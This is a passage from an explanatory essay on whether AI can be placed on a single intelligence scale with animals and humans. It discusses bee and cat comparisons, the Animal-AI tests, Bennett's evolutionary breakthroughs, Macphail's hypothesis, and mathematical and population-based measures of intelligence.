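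If machines need only a thousandth of the computation that brains need, software with human abilities should arrive much sooner than Cotra expected. When Shor put this lower requirement into Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor considered the evidence too weak for such a large change and suggested 2045 instead.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison was biased in favour of the model. Bees also use their eyes for tasks such as detecting movement and judging distance, and can probably recognise a wider range of images, while the model only sorts pictures. Shah added that a bee might sometimes know the right answer but want to do something else. He made what he called a wild guess that these differences would reduce the machines' advantage by a factor of about 50, from 1,000 to 20. He too arrived at a date of about 2045.

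Shah's objection is more convincing than his number, because the ratio depends heavily on the task. Shor points out that a person uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to do addition, which doesn't mean that desktop computers are quadrillions of times closer to some goal than people are. The bees were also more sample-efficient than the model, needing far fewer practice tasks, though evolution may have given them a head start.

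The study therefore shows that a model could match one of a bee's abilities with little compute, not that AI had reached the level of a bee. As a better test of that, one of Shor's readers proposed combining all the available programs into a drone and seeing how much of a bee's behaviour it could reproduce.

### LeCun's cat

The chief executive of Google DeepMind has compared AI's intelligence to a cat's. Yann LeCun, who developed the type of neural network behind much of modern computer vision, thinks cats are well ahead of AI. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his argument, which starts from the size of a cat's brain.

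800 million neurons × 2,000 synapses each = 1.6 trillion synapses

LeCun treats a synapse as the equivalent of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total, which would make it about the size of a cat's brain by this measure. Yet LeCun said a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent, "actually much better than the biggest LLMs" (large language models). Since AI is already this large, he concluded that it lacks some important concept.

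This follows only if the two sizes are comparable. Language Log objects that a synapse, together with the branching cells it connects, is much more complicated than a parameter. If each synapse were equivalent to a hundred parameters, the cat's brain would be about a hundred times larger than GPT-4, and size alone might explain its advantage. One reader argued the opposite, that LeCun should have compared GPT-4 with only a smaller part of the cat's brain, because much of the brain handles things a language model doesn't have to do, like walking and keeping the heart beating.

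Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, also counts connections but draws the opposite conclusion. In interviews in 2023, he said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet a model knew far more than any one person. He suggested that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. Hinton also believes language models understand what they write.

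LeCun and Hinton could both be right, because they are describing different abilities. Hinton is thinking of knowledge, where a model with a hundredth as many connections as a human brain is far ahead of any person. In physical skill, which LeCun has in mind, a model with as many connections as a cat's brain is far behind the cat. If both are right, the number of connections is a poor guide to how AI compares with humans or cats.

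In an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun still held that current AI doesn't come close to the intelligence of animals, "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan". In April he told an audience that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He expected that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that AI was on a good path towards human intelligence.

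LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts how the world would change if the system took a particular action. An animal with a world model can try out several actions in its head and pick the best. LeCun doubts that language models can acquire a good one. Text is relatively easy to predict because the number of possible next words is finite, and a model can assign a probability to each. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, in which countless details are unpredictable. LeCun wants systems to learn a simplified description of the scene that omits those details, and to predict that instead. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue this idea, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end.

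Some of LeCun's 2024 list is out of date. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and can complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, which requires reasoning and some kind of planning. A claim that cats reason better than the best models is no longer defensible. His claim about the physical world has held up better, though "completely helpless" is an exaggeration now that robots can often untie a bow and sometimes screw in a light bulb.

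Those results don't show whether robots are ahead of cats, because a cat has no hands and can't do either task. Cats are good at leaping onto a narrow shelf or catching a mouse, and neither robot test involved anything similar. Robots could become very good at housework and still be much worse than cats at jumping and hunting.

### Animal experiments as video games

Researchers can avoid the problem of different bodies by giving every participant the same simulated body. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a three-dimensional video game for this purpose. The player controls a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. Touching green or yellow balls earns points, and touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the game. The score drops steadily, so speed helps. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks to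 recreate many well-known animal experiments.

Some of these experiments test detours, where the player has to go around a barrier to reach the reward. Others test object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. For example, a green ball might roll behind a wall, and the player has to look for it there. The hardest tasks require a simple tool, such as a block that the player has to push into place to reach the reward.

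In 2019 the team held a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, with 300 such tasks in three versions each. Crosby, Beyret and colleagues explain in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020) that psychologists designed experiments like these to rule out distractions that could hide the skill being tested. More than 60 teams entered. They could train their programs in the arena with all the objects, but the organisers kept the tasks secret. Most of the programs used reinforcement learning, and some had extra help from their designers. The winner, Trrrrr, earned a reward in training for moving upwards, so it learned to look for ramps.

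The programs did well on some tasks, such as Y-mazes, where the player chooses between two branches with different rewards. The best program passed 61 of the 69 Y-maze tests, and the top ten teams averaged 76 percent, according to the Animal-AI Olympics website.

For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues then gave 40 of the tasks to children aged six to ten. After excluding participants who failed too many of the easiest tasks, they compared 52 children with 30 of the programs. The children earned an average of 61 percent of the available points, and the programs averaged 34 percent. The best program, ironbar, earned 49 percent.

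The two groups did about equally well at fetching a visible reward and at choosing the better of two rewards. The children were significantly better at everything else, including detours and finding hidden objects. Both groups did badly on the tool tasks, though at least six children solved every task.

The programs' mistakes also suggest that they had learned shortcuts. They did much worse on a simple fetching task when the walls, floor and ceiling were an unusual colour, though colour was irrelevant to reaching the reward. Moving the starting point and the reward in one detour task also changed their results. A player that understood detours would have coped with both changes, as the children did.

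But the children's average was below the average pass mark. This is a useful warning because people often judge machines against an idealised human, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Voudouris and colleagues give the example of bending a wire into a hook, a task from animal research. It looks easy, but children don't reliably think of doing it until they are eight to ten years old.

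Despite its name, the study included no animals apart from humans. Crows and chimpanzees have done many of the original experiments in laboratories, but with real objects and their own bodies. Voudouris and colleagues hope that animals will eventually play the game with a joystick or a touchscreen. Until they do, Animal-AI can rank programs against children, but not against animals, on tasks taken from animal research.

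Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, also tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the 40 tasks that the children had done. After each move, the model received a picture of the arena and replied with written commands to turn a number of degrees or go a certain distance. None of the models had any special training for the game.

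The models solved some of the easiest tasks and very few of the harder ones. They did worse than the children at every level and never did better than the ten best programs from the competition. Showing them a worked example made little difference overall, though it helped GPT-4o with choices and obstacles. All three models are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable would do.

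### Performance and competence

A model could fail these tasks because it doesn't understand objects, or because it can't steer. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines often overlook this difference. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people make mistakes in their own language. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

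A test can hide competence by demanding too much of the body or the senses, or by offering something the animal doesn't want. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show infants an object that seems to float in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expected it to fall. (LeCun has another explanation for some of the dropped toys, which is that eight-month-olds throw them to find out about gravity.)

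A fairer test can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to talk, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language than their failure to speak is.

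Firestone applies the same reasoning to image classifiers. Some of them confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This doesn't prove that they see nothing like we do, because the strange answer comes partly from the rules of the test, which make a classifier choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same patterns and a short list that included the machine's answer, people tended to choose that answer more often than chance would predict.

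Firestone's example of a real difference has become less convincing. In one study, nine vision networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The researchers thought that networks without feedback, in which signals travel only forwards, were fundamentally bad at learning such relations. Five months after Firestone's article, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning might not require feedback. A failure that persists across several fair tests can still be a limitation of the particular networks tested.

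The distinction also changes how to interpret the honeybee result. The bees were right about 60 percent of the time whether the correct picture was an exact copy of the sample or just belonged to the same category. Exact copies should have been easier if categories were the difficult part, so something that affected both tests was probably holding the bees back. Shor blamed the small apparent size of the pictures, while Shah suggested that the bees sometimes wanted to do something else.

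Another experiment that Shor mentions helps to separate these explanations. Bees that had to tell symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones were right about 85 percent of the time. Suppose they always knew the answer and made mistakes only when they didn't care and picked at random. Half of their random picks would be right, so they must have picked at random on 30 percent of visits. If bees choosing among four pictures in the maze also always knew the answer and were just as indifferent, they would be right about 78 percent of the time (70 + 30 ÷ 4). They were right only 60 percent of the time, so indifference is probably not the whole explanation, unless bees were much more indifferent in the maze than in the shape experiment.

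Showing the bees larger pictures would directly test Shor's explanation. If they then got 90 percent right, their score would go from below the model's to well above it, without any change in their competence. A fair comparison would have to give the model larger pictures too.

The language models in Animal-AI faced more obstacles than the bees did. They saw only one still picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned right around never saw a ball it had passed halfway through the turn. They often aimed slightly off and rolled just past a ball. Mecattaf and colleagues also limited them to 30 sets of commands per task to save money, and gave them no memory of earlier tasks. The children could steer continuously with the arrow keys and learn from one task to the next.

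These obstacles make the harder levels almost useless for judging the models' competence. If a model often misses a ball in plain view, missing a hidden one reveals little about whether it understands that hidden objects still exist. Researchers could let the models see and steer continuously, or follow another of Firestone's suggestions and put the same restrictions on people. Children's scores would probably fall if they had to type "turn 90" and then wait for a still picture. If they fell to the models' level, the controls would explain the gap, but if the children still did much better, the models would probably lack some understanding of objects, as Nim lacked grammar.

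For practical purposes, however, performance can matter more than competence. A robot that can predict exactly how a glass will fall but can't catch it is not much use in a kitchen. LeCun's argument is about both what machines understand and what they can do, and a fairer test would mainly help assess what they understand.

### Counting evolutionary steps

Each of these experiments covers only a few abilities. Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who also publishes research on brain evolution, has described the whole route from the first brains to human ones. In *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), he argues that many separate changes to the brain make sense as parts of five major advances. In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, an article about his later book, he judges which of these advances AI has repeated.

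| Breakthrough | First appeared in | What it made possible | Does AI have it, according to Bennett? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Early worm-like animals | Moving towards good things and away from bad ones | Yes |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning by trial and error | Yes |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Imagining the results of an action before taking it | No |
| Mentalizing | Early primates | Working out what others, or one's future self, will want or know | No |
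| Speaking | Early humans | Language | Yes |

Steering needs very few neurons. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can find food by going forward when the smell gets stronger and turning at random when it gets weaker. Reinforcing lets an animal learn a sequence of actions, because its brain predicts rewards and adjusts its behaviour when a prediction is wrong. Fish can learn to push buttons for food this way.

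Simulating lets an animal learn from actions it hasn't taken. Rats pause at a choice point and imagine the possible outcomes. Bennett's slides, *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*, describe rats that passed up an acceptable reward and then faced a long wait for a better one. The rats looked back, their brains again represented the option they had rejected, and they later chose differently. Mentalizing applies simulation to minds, so a primate that isn't thirsty can prepare for being thirsty later.

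AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, works through possible future moves before choosing one. Bennett doesn't count this as simulating, because a board game has fixed rules and a limited set of moves, while a squirrel jumping between trees has endless options and imperfect information. His claim about rats is similar to LeCun's about cats. He thinks the key to building a robot that could do the laundry is in the tiny brains of squirrels, rats and other mammals.

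Bennett's answers imply that AI has repeated three of the five breakthroughs, or 60 percent, though he doesn't calculate a percentage himself. Other ways of dividing the same history give different percentages, even if we accept all his judgements about AI.

| What to count | Total | Covered by AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Breakthroughs before the first missing one | 5 | 2 | 40% |
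| Breakthroughs, with simulating and mentalizing combined | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Changes in anatomy | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Abilities | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Years from the first brains to today | 600 million | 450 million | 75% |

Every row is defensible. Someone who thinks the steps have to come in order would stop at the first gap and get 40 percent. Simulating and mentalizing can be combined because Bennett describes them as the same computation with different inputs. The ten changes in anatomy come from his slides, and AI lacks three of them if we leave out the ones that gave mammals and primates their new brain areas. The last row counts the time before early mammals appeared, which Bennett puts at 150 million years ago.

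The 15 abilities also come from the slides, and the 60 percent figure is based on the oversimplified assumption that AI has either all or none of the abilities in each group. The slides put learning by imitation in the primate group, which AI supposedly lacks, but they also describe a 2004 self-driving system that inferred a driver's goals and then taught itself to pursue them. Counting imitation among AI's abilities raises the share to 67 percent.

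Changing the standard for a breakthrough has an even larger effect. If planning in a board game counts as simulating, AI has four of the five breakthroughs, or 80 percent. Bennett's evidence that AI lacked mentalizing was that it couldn't reliably infer what people meant by their requests. Language models have become much better at this since he wrote. Someone who credited them with mentalizing could put AI at 100 percent, even though no robot can move through a tree like a squirrel.

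Language makes it hard to use the breakthroughs to measure AI's progress. In Bennett's account, our ancestors could develop language only because they could already mentalize. If AI has language without mentalizing, the order that evolution followed doesn't apply to machines, and the breakthroughs are not a sequence that every intelligence must go through. If the order does apply, AI must already have some of what Bennett thinks it lacks.

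In *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, Bennett (2021) warns readers not to use his hypotheses to compare humans with other living species. His list includes only abilities that arose among the ancestors of humans, so it omits the echolocation of bats. Some of the listed abilities also evolved independently in other animals. Memory for particular events, which he traces to early mammals in our own line, seems to have evolved separately in birds and in the group that includes octopuses. The list is even less suited to ranking machines than animals, because machines have no place in the family tree.

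## Whether one scale can hold animals, people and machines

Claims that AI has reached the level of an insect or a cat assume that animals fit on one scale. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s, when M. E. Bitterman gave the same kinds of problem to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. Bitterman concluded in *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1965) that animals on different rungs of the "evolutionary ladder" differ in kind, not only in degree.

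Bitterman tested several species on two learning problems, running each with places and with visual patterns as the options. In the first problem, the animal learned which of two options brought a reward, and then the experimenter swapped them repeatedly. Rats learned each swap faster than the one before, while goldfish seemed not to improve. In the second, each option had a fixed chance of bringing a reward. Bitterman classed each result as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Rats and monkeys were ratlike in all four cases, pigeons in three and turtles in two. Treated as a score, this puts a turtle halfway between a goldfish and a rat, which is the same kind of statement as "AI is 50 percent of the way to a human".

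### The ladder and the tree

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that animals can't be ranked on a single scale. Macphail (1987) explains their argument in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. The scale comes from the *scala naturae*, Aristotle's ranking of living things from lowest to highest, which Darwin's theory replaced with a branching tree. Living species are all at the tips of branches, and none is higher than another. Rats didn't descend from goldfish, turtles or pigeons. Rats and goldfish share an ancestor that lived more than 400 million years ago, and both lines have kept evolving since, so turtles can't be an intermediate stage between them.

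The idea of a ladder of animals survived as the "phylogenetic scale." Marino (2024) points out that this name sounds scientific because it appears to describe how species are related, but the scale only ranks modern animals against each other.

Hodos and Campbell were right about ancestry, but their argument doesn't rule out every ranking. If one animal can solve all the problems that another can and more, we can reasonably call the first more intelligent, whatever its ancestry. Greenberg defended the idea of evolutionary levels against their criticism. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts that evolution is a tree but notes that some steps must come before others.

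According to Macphail, a ladder of intelligence would be real only if every lineage added the same mental devices in the same order, with each device depending on the earlier ones. Animals from unrelated branches could then represent earlier and later stages. Nobody has shown that intelligence evolved this way. Machines have clearly not gained abilities in the order animals did, since a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and robots still can't reliably fold trousers.

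### Macphail's hypothesis

Euan Macphail, a psychologist at the University of York, reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and found no convincing evidence that any non-human species was more intelligent than any other. He proposed that researchers assume no difference until somebody demonstrates one. On this view, a goldfish and a chimpanzee have the same general ability to solve problems. Humans have that ability too, plus an inborn device for acquiring language, which makes them far better at solving problems of every kind.

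Macphail had a serious reason for this claim, absurd as it sounds. In Firestone's terms, an animal can perform badly without lacking competence. Macphail calls the other possible causes of failure, such as eyesight or hunger, contextual variables. Experimenters can't make a fish and a rat equally hungry, because it is unclear what equal hunger would mean. But they can repeat the test at many levels of hunger, and do the same for every other variable, until a difference in intelligence is the only plausible explanation left. Hardly anyone does this because it takes so long.

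Bitterman's work on goldfish shows how a comparison between species can go wrong. When experimenters cut rats' reward for running down an alley from 256 food pellets to 16, the rats ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming at the same speed. Bitterman inferred that rats form expectations and fish don't. But he later found that goldfish do learn to associate two stimuli that appear together, which is the kind of learning that expectations require. Rats also didn't show this slowdown in several studies that switched them to weaker sugar water.

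Macphail also had a prediction come true. Pigeons had done worse than rats in a maze with many arms, where the animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied. He suggested that something about the experiment caused the difference. Other researchers then made small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the original rats.

The weakness of Macphail's position is that an unexplained failure never has to count against it, because there is always another contextual variable to try and nobody has time to test them all. His definition of intelligence also excludes some differences between species in advance. Songbirds can learn songs and many other birds can't, but Macphail treats this as a separate skill because it doesn't help songbirds with other problems. That is a defensible use of the word, though someone interested in everything a brain can do would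 want to count song learning.

If Macphail is right, the scale for vertebrates has only two levels, one for humans and one for all the others, so "AI has reached the level of a cat" means the same as "AI has reached the level of a goldfish". Language models would be hard to place even on that scale. They have language, the one thing he thought separated people from other vertebrates, but on LeCun's account they lack much of what a cat has.

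*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) draws on more recent research and reaches a milder conclusion that humans are probably the most intelligent species, but it finds no difference in kind between them and other animals apart from complex language. It also cites evidence that crows and their relatives solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, even though birds and primates are only distantly related.

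### A general factor in other species

A ranking of species would be easier to defend if animals had something like the general factor in human test scores. Some researchers have looked for one by testing many members of a single species to see whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others. Others have compared whole species.

Within species, the results mostly favour a general factor. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments in which mice did five learning tasks and a single factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variation in their scores, close to the human figure of about 40 percent. Most birds tested gave similar results, but it took two factors to explain the scores of song sparrows. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that the share of variation explained by a general factor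 ranges from 30 to 60 percent across animal studies.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. In principal component analysis, a common way to extract such a factor, the first factor gets a share of the variation even if the tests have nothing in common. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

If five tests are completely uncorrelated, the general factor still accounts for 20 percent of the variance. An average correlation of 0.25 is enough to raise that share to 40 percent. A battery of 15 tests would need an average correlation of 0.36 to reach 40 percent, so equal percentages from batteries of different lengths don't mean that the general factor is equally strong.

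Small samples make the problem worse, because chance correlations inflate the first factor. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reviews three earlier searches for a general factor, in which 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25. Such studies typically tested fewer than 20 animals. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that misapplied factor methods can mislead, and they recommend other statistical models.

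Finding a common factor also doesn't show what causes it. If all the tasks in a battery involve learning that a colour or a place predicts food, animals that are good at this kind of learning will do well on all of them. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that animals rely more on such associations while people look for rules. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats its common factor as a statistical construct that still needs validation.

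Even a well-established factor within each species wouldn't rank the species against each other. It would show that some mice are generally better than other mice, but not whether mice are better than pigeons.

Comparisons between species give some support to a ranking, at least among primates. Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in the wild. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and the resulting ranking correlated at 0.7 with laboratory test results. But *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, cautions that a correlation across species might not come from shared mental mechanisms as it does in people. *A Modular Mind?*, which covers seven primate species, reports evidence against a single factor. Macaques and baboons differed only on particular kinds of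 task, and one factor could not fully account for chimpanzees' results.

### Ranking four animals

AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared two birds and two monkeys to find out whether the number of neurons or their layout mattered more. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have just over 3 billion neurons each, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many. Birds and primates have evolved separately for over 300 million years, and the upper part of a bird's brain is laid out very differently, with clusters of neurons where mammals have layers. Even with only four species, the ranking depended heavily on the choice of evidence.

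They collected reports of how each animal and its close relatives behave in the wild, and removed details that would identify it as a bird or a monkey where they could. A panel of six and 77 people recruited online then rated how mentally demanding the behaviour seemed. The online group's average ratings produced these orders:

| Behaviour | Order, from highest rating to lowest |
|---|---|
| Tool use | Squirrel monkey and macaw about equal, far ahead of the other two |
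| Social life | Macaw, grey parrot, squirrel monkey, owl monkey |
| Finding the way and choosing shelter | Owl monkey, squirrel monkey, grey parrot, macaw |
| Care of young | No reliable differences; too little information on the owl monkey |

The four animals rank in exactly opposite orders for social life and for finding their way, though several of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Their averages across the two categories are all within about a tenth of a point of each other.

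The result that animals with more neurons seemed more intelligent depends almost entirely on tool use. The raters considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence, and the two animals with fewer neurons ranked lowest because nobody had reported them using tools in the wild. But grey parrots do use tools in captivity. They may not need to in the wild, or biologists may not have watched them for long enough. Much of the information on grey parrots came from two sources by the same author.

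AI Impacts calls its method noisy and did not check it against any other measure of animal intelligence. People's ratings of their acquaintances' intelligence correlate with test scores at only about 0.3, and the raters in this study had never met the animals. The study is weak evidence that bird and monkey brains with the same number of neurons are about equally capable. It does little to support a ranking of hundreds of species, and even less to support one that includes machines.

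### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected the 70 definitions of intelligence, also proposed a mathematical one in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate. The definition doesn't refer to humans, animals or any other population.

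Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence score. The agent π can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, so a bee, a person and a program all qualify. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The term 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for more.

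Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. A takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8, and B takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. The first agent earns 0.4 in A and 1.0 in B. The second earns 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

First agent: 0.4 ÷ 8 + 1.0 ÷ 32 = 0.081

Second agent: 0.6 ÷ 8 + 0.4 ÷ 32 = 0.088

The second agent is slightly more intelligent by this measure because it does better in the simpler environment, although its ordinary average is much lower (0.5 against 0.7).

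In theory, this score solves most of the problems with percentages of intelligence. It has a true zero, for an agent that never earns any reward, so it would make sense to say that one agent has twice the score of another. Its definition also specifies in advance how to combine different abilities.

Nobody can calculate this measure. To find the shortest program that simulates an environment, you would have to check whether any shorter program does the same. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. You can improve your estimate by finding shorter programs, but you can't in general know whether you have found the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Researchers can test agents on a sample of simple environments, but the score then depends on the sample.

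Even with unlimited computing power, the scores would depend on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine, because it determines the length of each program. If a different machine needs 5 bits for A and 3 for B, their weights swap. The first agent then scores 0.138 and the second 0.069, so the ranking reverses and the first agent is rated twice as intelligent.

The choice of machine has a limited effect on program length, as defenders of the measure can point out. Any general-purpose machine can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so the two lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. But each bit can double or halve a weight, so a translator only 100 bits long allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, there is some reference machine on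 which it gets almost the highest possible score. Most people would reject the contrived machines in the proof as unnatural, but then the ranking depends on someone's judgement of what is natural, which is the kind of choice the definition was supposed to remove.

### Measuring by difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, who helped to create the Animal-AI tests, takes a more practical approach, measuring what an agent can do by the difficulty of the tasks it can handle. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) plot an agent's success rate at each level of difficulty and define its capability as the area under the curve.

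capability = sum over difficulties of (success rate × width of the difficulty step)

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond has a capability of 5, and so does an agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. The first agent is more *general*, in the researchers' sense, because it solves everything up to its limit, while the second fails even some easy tasks. This separates capability from generality, which "general intelligence" usually combines, and allows for a system that can do a very wide range of simple things and nothing hard.

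People and programs can rank differently on capability than on generality. On one set of letter puzzles, a human had higher generality than a program but lower capability. On another benchmark, people and simple learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general.

The method needs a measure of difficulty, which can be a property of the task itself, such as the number of parts in a puzzle or the amount of noise in a picture. It then needs no comparison group, so a crow's results don't depend on which other animals were tested. This avoids a limitation of ordinary intelligence tests, whose scores describe a person's position in a group.

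But a question can be difficult in several ways at once. A word problem might need simple arithmetic but a very large vocabulary. In 2025, some of the same researchers introduced ADeLe, a set of scales that rates each question separately on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, attention, social understanding and several kinds of knowledge. A language model follows written rules to rate the demand on each dimension from level 0 to level 5 and above. Testers can then see how a system's success falls as the demand for one ability rises, and find the level it can handle.

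The levels for different abilities still have no common unit. Level 3 in reasoning and level 3 in attention are each three steps up a list of descriptions, but there is no reason to think the steps are the same size. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by tying every level to the share of the world's population that would succeed at tasks of that level.

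### One person in ten, a hundred or a thousand

Their formula turns the share of people who would answer a question correctly, *p*, into a level.

level = −log(*p*), taken to base *B*

With base 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred can, and level 3 if one in a thousand can. An AI system that can answer level 3 questions in reasoning and level 1 questions in social understanding would match one person in a thousand on the first and one in ten on the second.

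No test has ever used a fair sample of the whole world, so the researchers started from five sources that were available.

| Source | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in mathematics, reading and science |
| TIMSS, 2003 and 2011 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 in mathematics and science |
| ICAR | Mostly young adults, many of them American | 25 in verbal reasoning and completing series |
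| UK Biobank | 168,415 people in Britain, mostly middle-aged or older | 13, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 people in the United States and Britain | 401 on varied subjects |

Language models extrapolated from the groups that took each test to everyone else. For example, one PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his stride, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19 percent of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. The model receives the question, the answer, the 19 percent figure and a description of the pupils, and estimates what share of all living people would succeed, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness. An estimate of 5 percent would move the question from level 0.7 to level 1.3.

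The researchers tested whether models can make such adjustments by giving them the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asking for the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. They also published how accurate the subgroup's rate would be as an estimate if left unchanged, so readers can see what the models' adjustments added.

| Test | Method | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with the true rates |
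|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | Subgroup's rate unchanged | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| ICAR | Five language models | 3.0 to 4.3 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| TIMSS | Subgroup's rate unchanged | 12.9 | 0.83 |
| TIMSS | Five language models | 12.1 to 16.4 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The models cut the error by 37 to 56 percent on ICAR, but on TIMSS they did worse overall than leaving the figures unchanged. Two of the five reduced the TIMSS error slightly, but all five had a lower correlation. The correlations may not be exactly comparable, because the unchanged figures are averages across countries.

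The failure on TIMSS matters more because its samples, like the world's population, come from many countries. Romero and colleagues sorted the countries into two clusters. The correlation was moderate (about 0.59) for the cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, but almost zero (0.02) for the one that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. The researchers see this as a sign that the method gets predictably worse with cultural distance, and they expect better models to help. It is also a serious problem for a scale based on the whole world's population, because people from those first three countries are a small minority of it.

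The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the sample whose result the model had to estimate. The real task's final step is from pupils or volunteers to all of humanity, including babies and people with dementia, and nobody knows the true answer for that step. The models' world estimates differed from the ICAR sample's results by an average of 17 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. If half the sample answered a question correctly, lowering that rate by 17 points gives level 0.5, and lowering it by 34 gives level 0.8.

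The estimates showed that base 10 is wrong for most abilities. For each ability, the researchers compared the levels from the written rules with the estimated success rates, using only questions where that ability was the greatest demand.

| Ability | Fitted base: how many times rarer success becomes with each level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes to read and complete) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
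| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

Going up three levels makes success about 33,000 times rarer for volume, but only twice as rare for spatial reasoning. Before the scales were corrected for such differences, a chart showing an AI system at level 4 in both would have been very misleading. For social understanding, people's estimated success rose at higher levels, probably because there were too few hard questions. After the correction, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI compares better with people on knowledge than on other abilities.

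The bases for high levels are still partly guesswork. School tests contain few questions that only one pupil in a thousand can answer, because such questions would provide almost no information about the other 999. In a group of 189 people, the rarest observable success is one in 189, or level 2.3, whereas level 5 means one person in 100,000.

### Animals, and abilities that no human has

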